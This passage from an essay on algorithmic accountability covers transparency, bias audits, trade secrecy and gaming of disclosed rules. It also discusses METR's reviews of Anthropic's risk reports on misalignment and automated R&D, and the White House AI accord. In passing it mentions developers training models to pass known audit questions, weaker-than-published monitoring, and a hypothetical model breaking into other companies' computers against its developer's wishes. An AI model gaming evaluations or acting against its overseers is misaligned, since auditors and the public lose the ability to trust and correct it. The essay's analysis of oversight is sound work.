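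Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system, at the organisations, rules and workers that make it function, and not only inside it. This is a strong argument against relying on transparency alone, but not against transparency itself. To fine Uber, the Dutch authority needed both information about how the company's software blocked drivers and the power to act on it.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. A rejected applicant who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is hiding something or has nothing to publish.

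### Secrecy and gaming

Disclosure also has drawbacks. A complete log of loan decisions would contain applicants' private finances, and a public description of how a bank detects fraud would help fraudsters. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse disclosure to everyone, since a court can examine a formula without publishing it. The Court of Justice now requires this when a company claims that its scoring method is secret.

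People may also game a rule once they know it, though how much this matters depends on the rule. If a lender reveals that paying bills on time raises a score, applicants who start paying on time become safer customers. If it reveals that applications containing the word "stable" do better, applicants will add the word and be no more likely to repay. A rule that stops working once people know it probably relied on a sign of creditworthiness that is easy to fake, and a regulator might reasonably ask why the lender used it.

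Organisations can game the tests that others use to check them. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. An AI developer that knows an auditor's questions in advance could likewise train a model to do well on them, so auditors have good reason to keep some of their tests secret from developers.

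*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, suggests a way to reduce the conflict between keeping a rule secret and letting others check it. Before using a rule, a lender would publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that does not reveal the rule but would no longer match if anyone changed it. An auditor could later confirm that the lender had applied the same rule to everyone. This would stop a lender from inventing a respectable rule after a complaint, although a rule applied to everyone can still be unfair.

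### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Another compromise is for a trusted outsider to read the secret material and publish a judgement. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

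Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider with access can therefore correct an impression created by selective disclosure, even if nobody meant to mislead.

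Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish that the models were safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had only Anthropic's own account, so they could judge whether its reasoning was convincing but could not check the account against the original records.

METR has since had much better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. The company wants outsiders to report on evidence it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and it says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic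 risk was low. But after reading a private version of the report and extensive internal data, they thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR's better access did not let the public see more. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reporting no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Readers can at least learn from such statements how much they have to take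 on trust. They have to take a great deal on trust in the October assessment, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and readers cannot examine it to choose among them.

In Bovens's terms, METR can question a company and pass judgement on it, and a critical review may damage the company's reputation. But METR needs the company's permission to review it, and it cannot order anyone to fix the problems it finds.

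### The White House accord

The US government has begun to extend outside auditing to more companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding.

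The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such an audit tests whether a company controls its system, but not whether the company's aims are acceptable. It would cover a model that breaks into other companies' computers against its developer's wishes, but not a credit model that lowers people's scores for moving house, because that model does what its designers wanted.

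The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the January deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

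The accord would give each company somebody whose job is to question it, which many organisations that use AI still lack. But the company chooses the auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but the law requires large public companies to have an audit, and regulators can fine or ban an auditor who approves false accounts.
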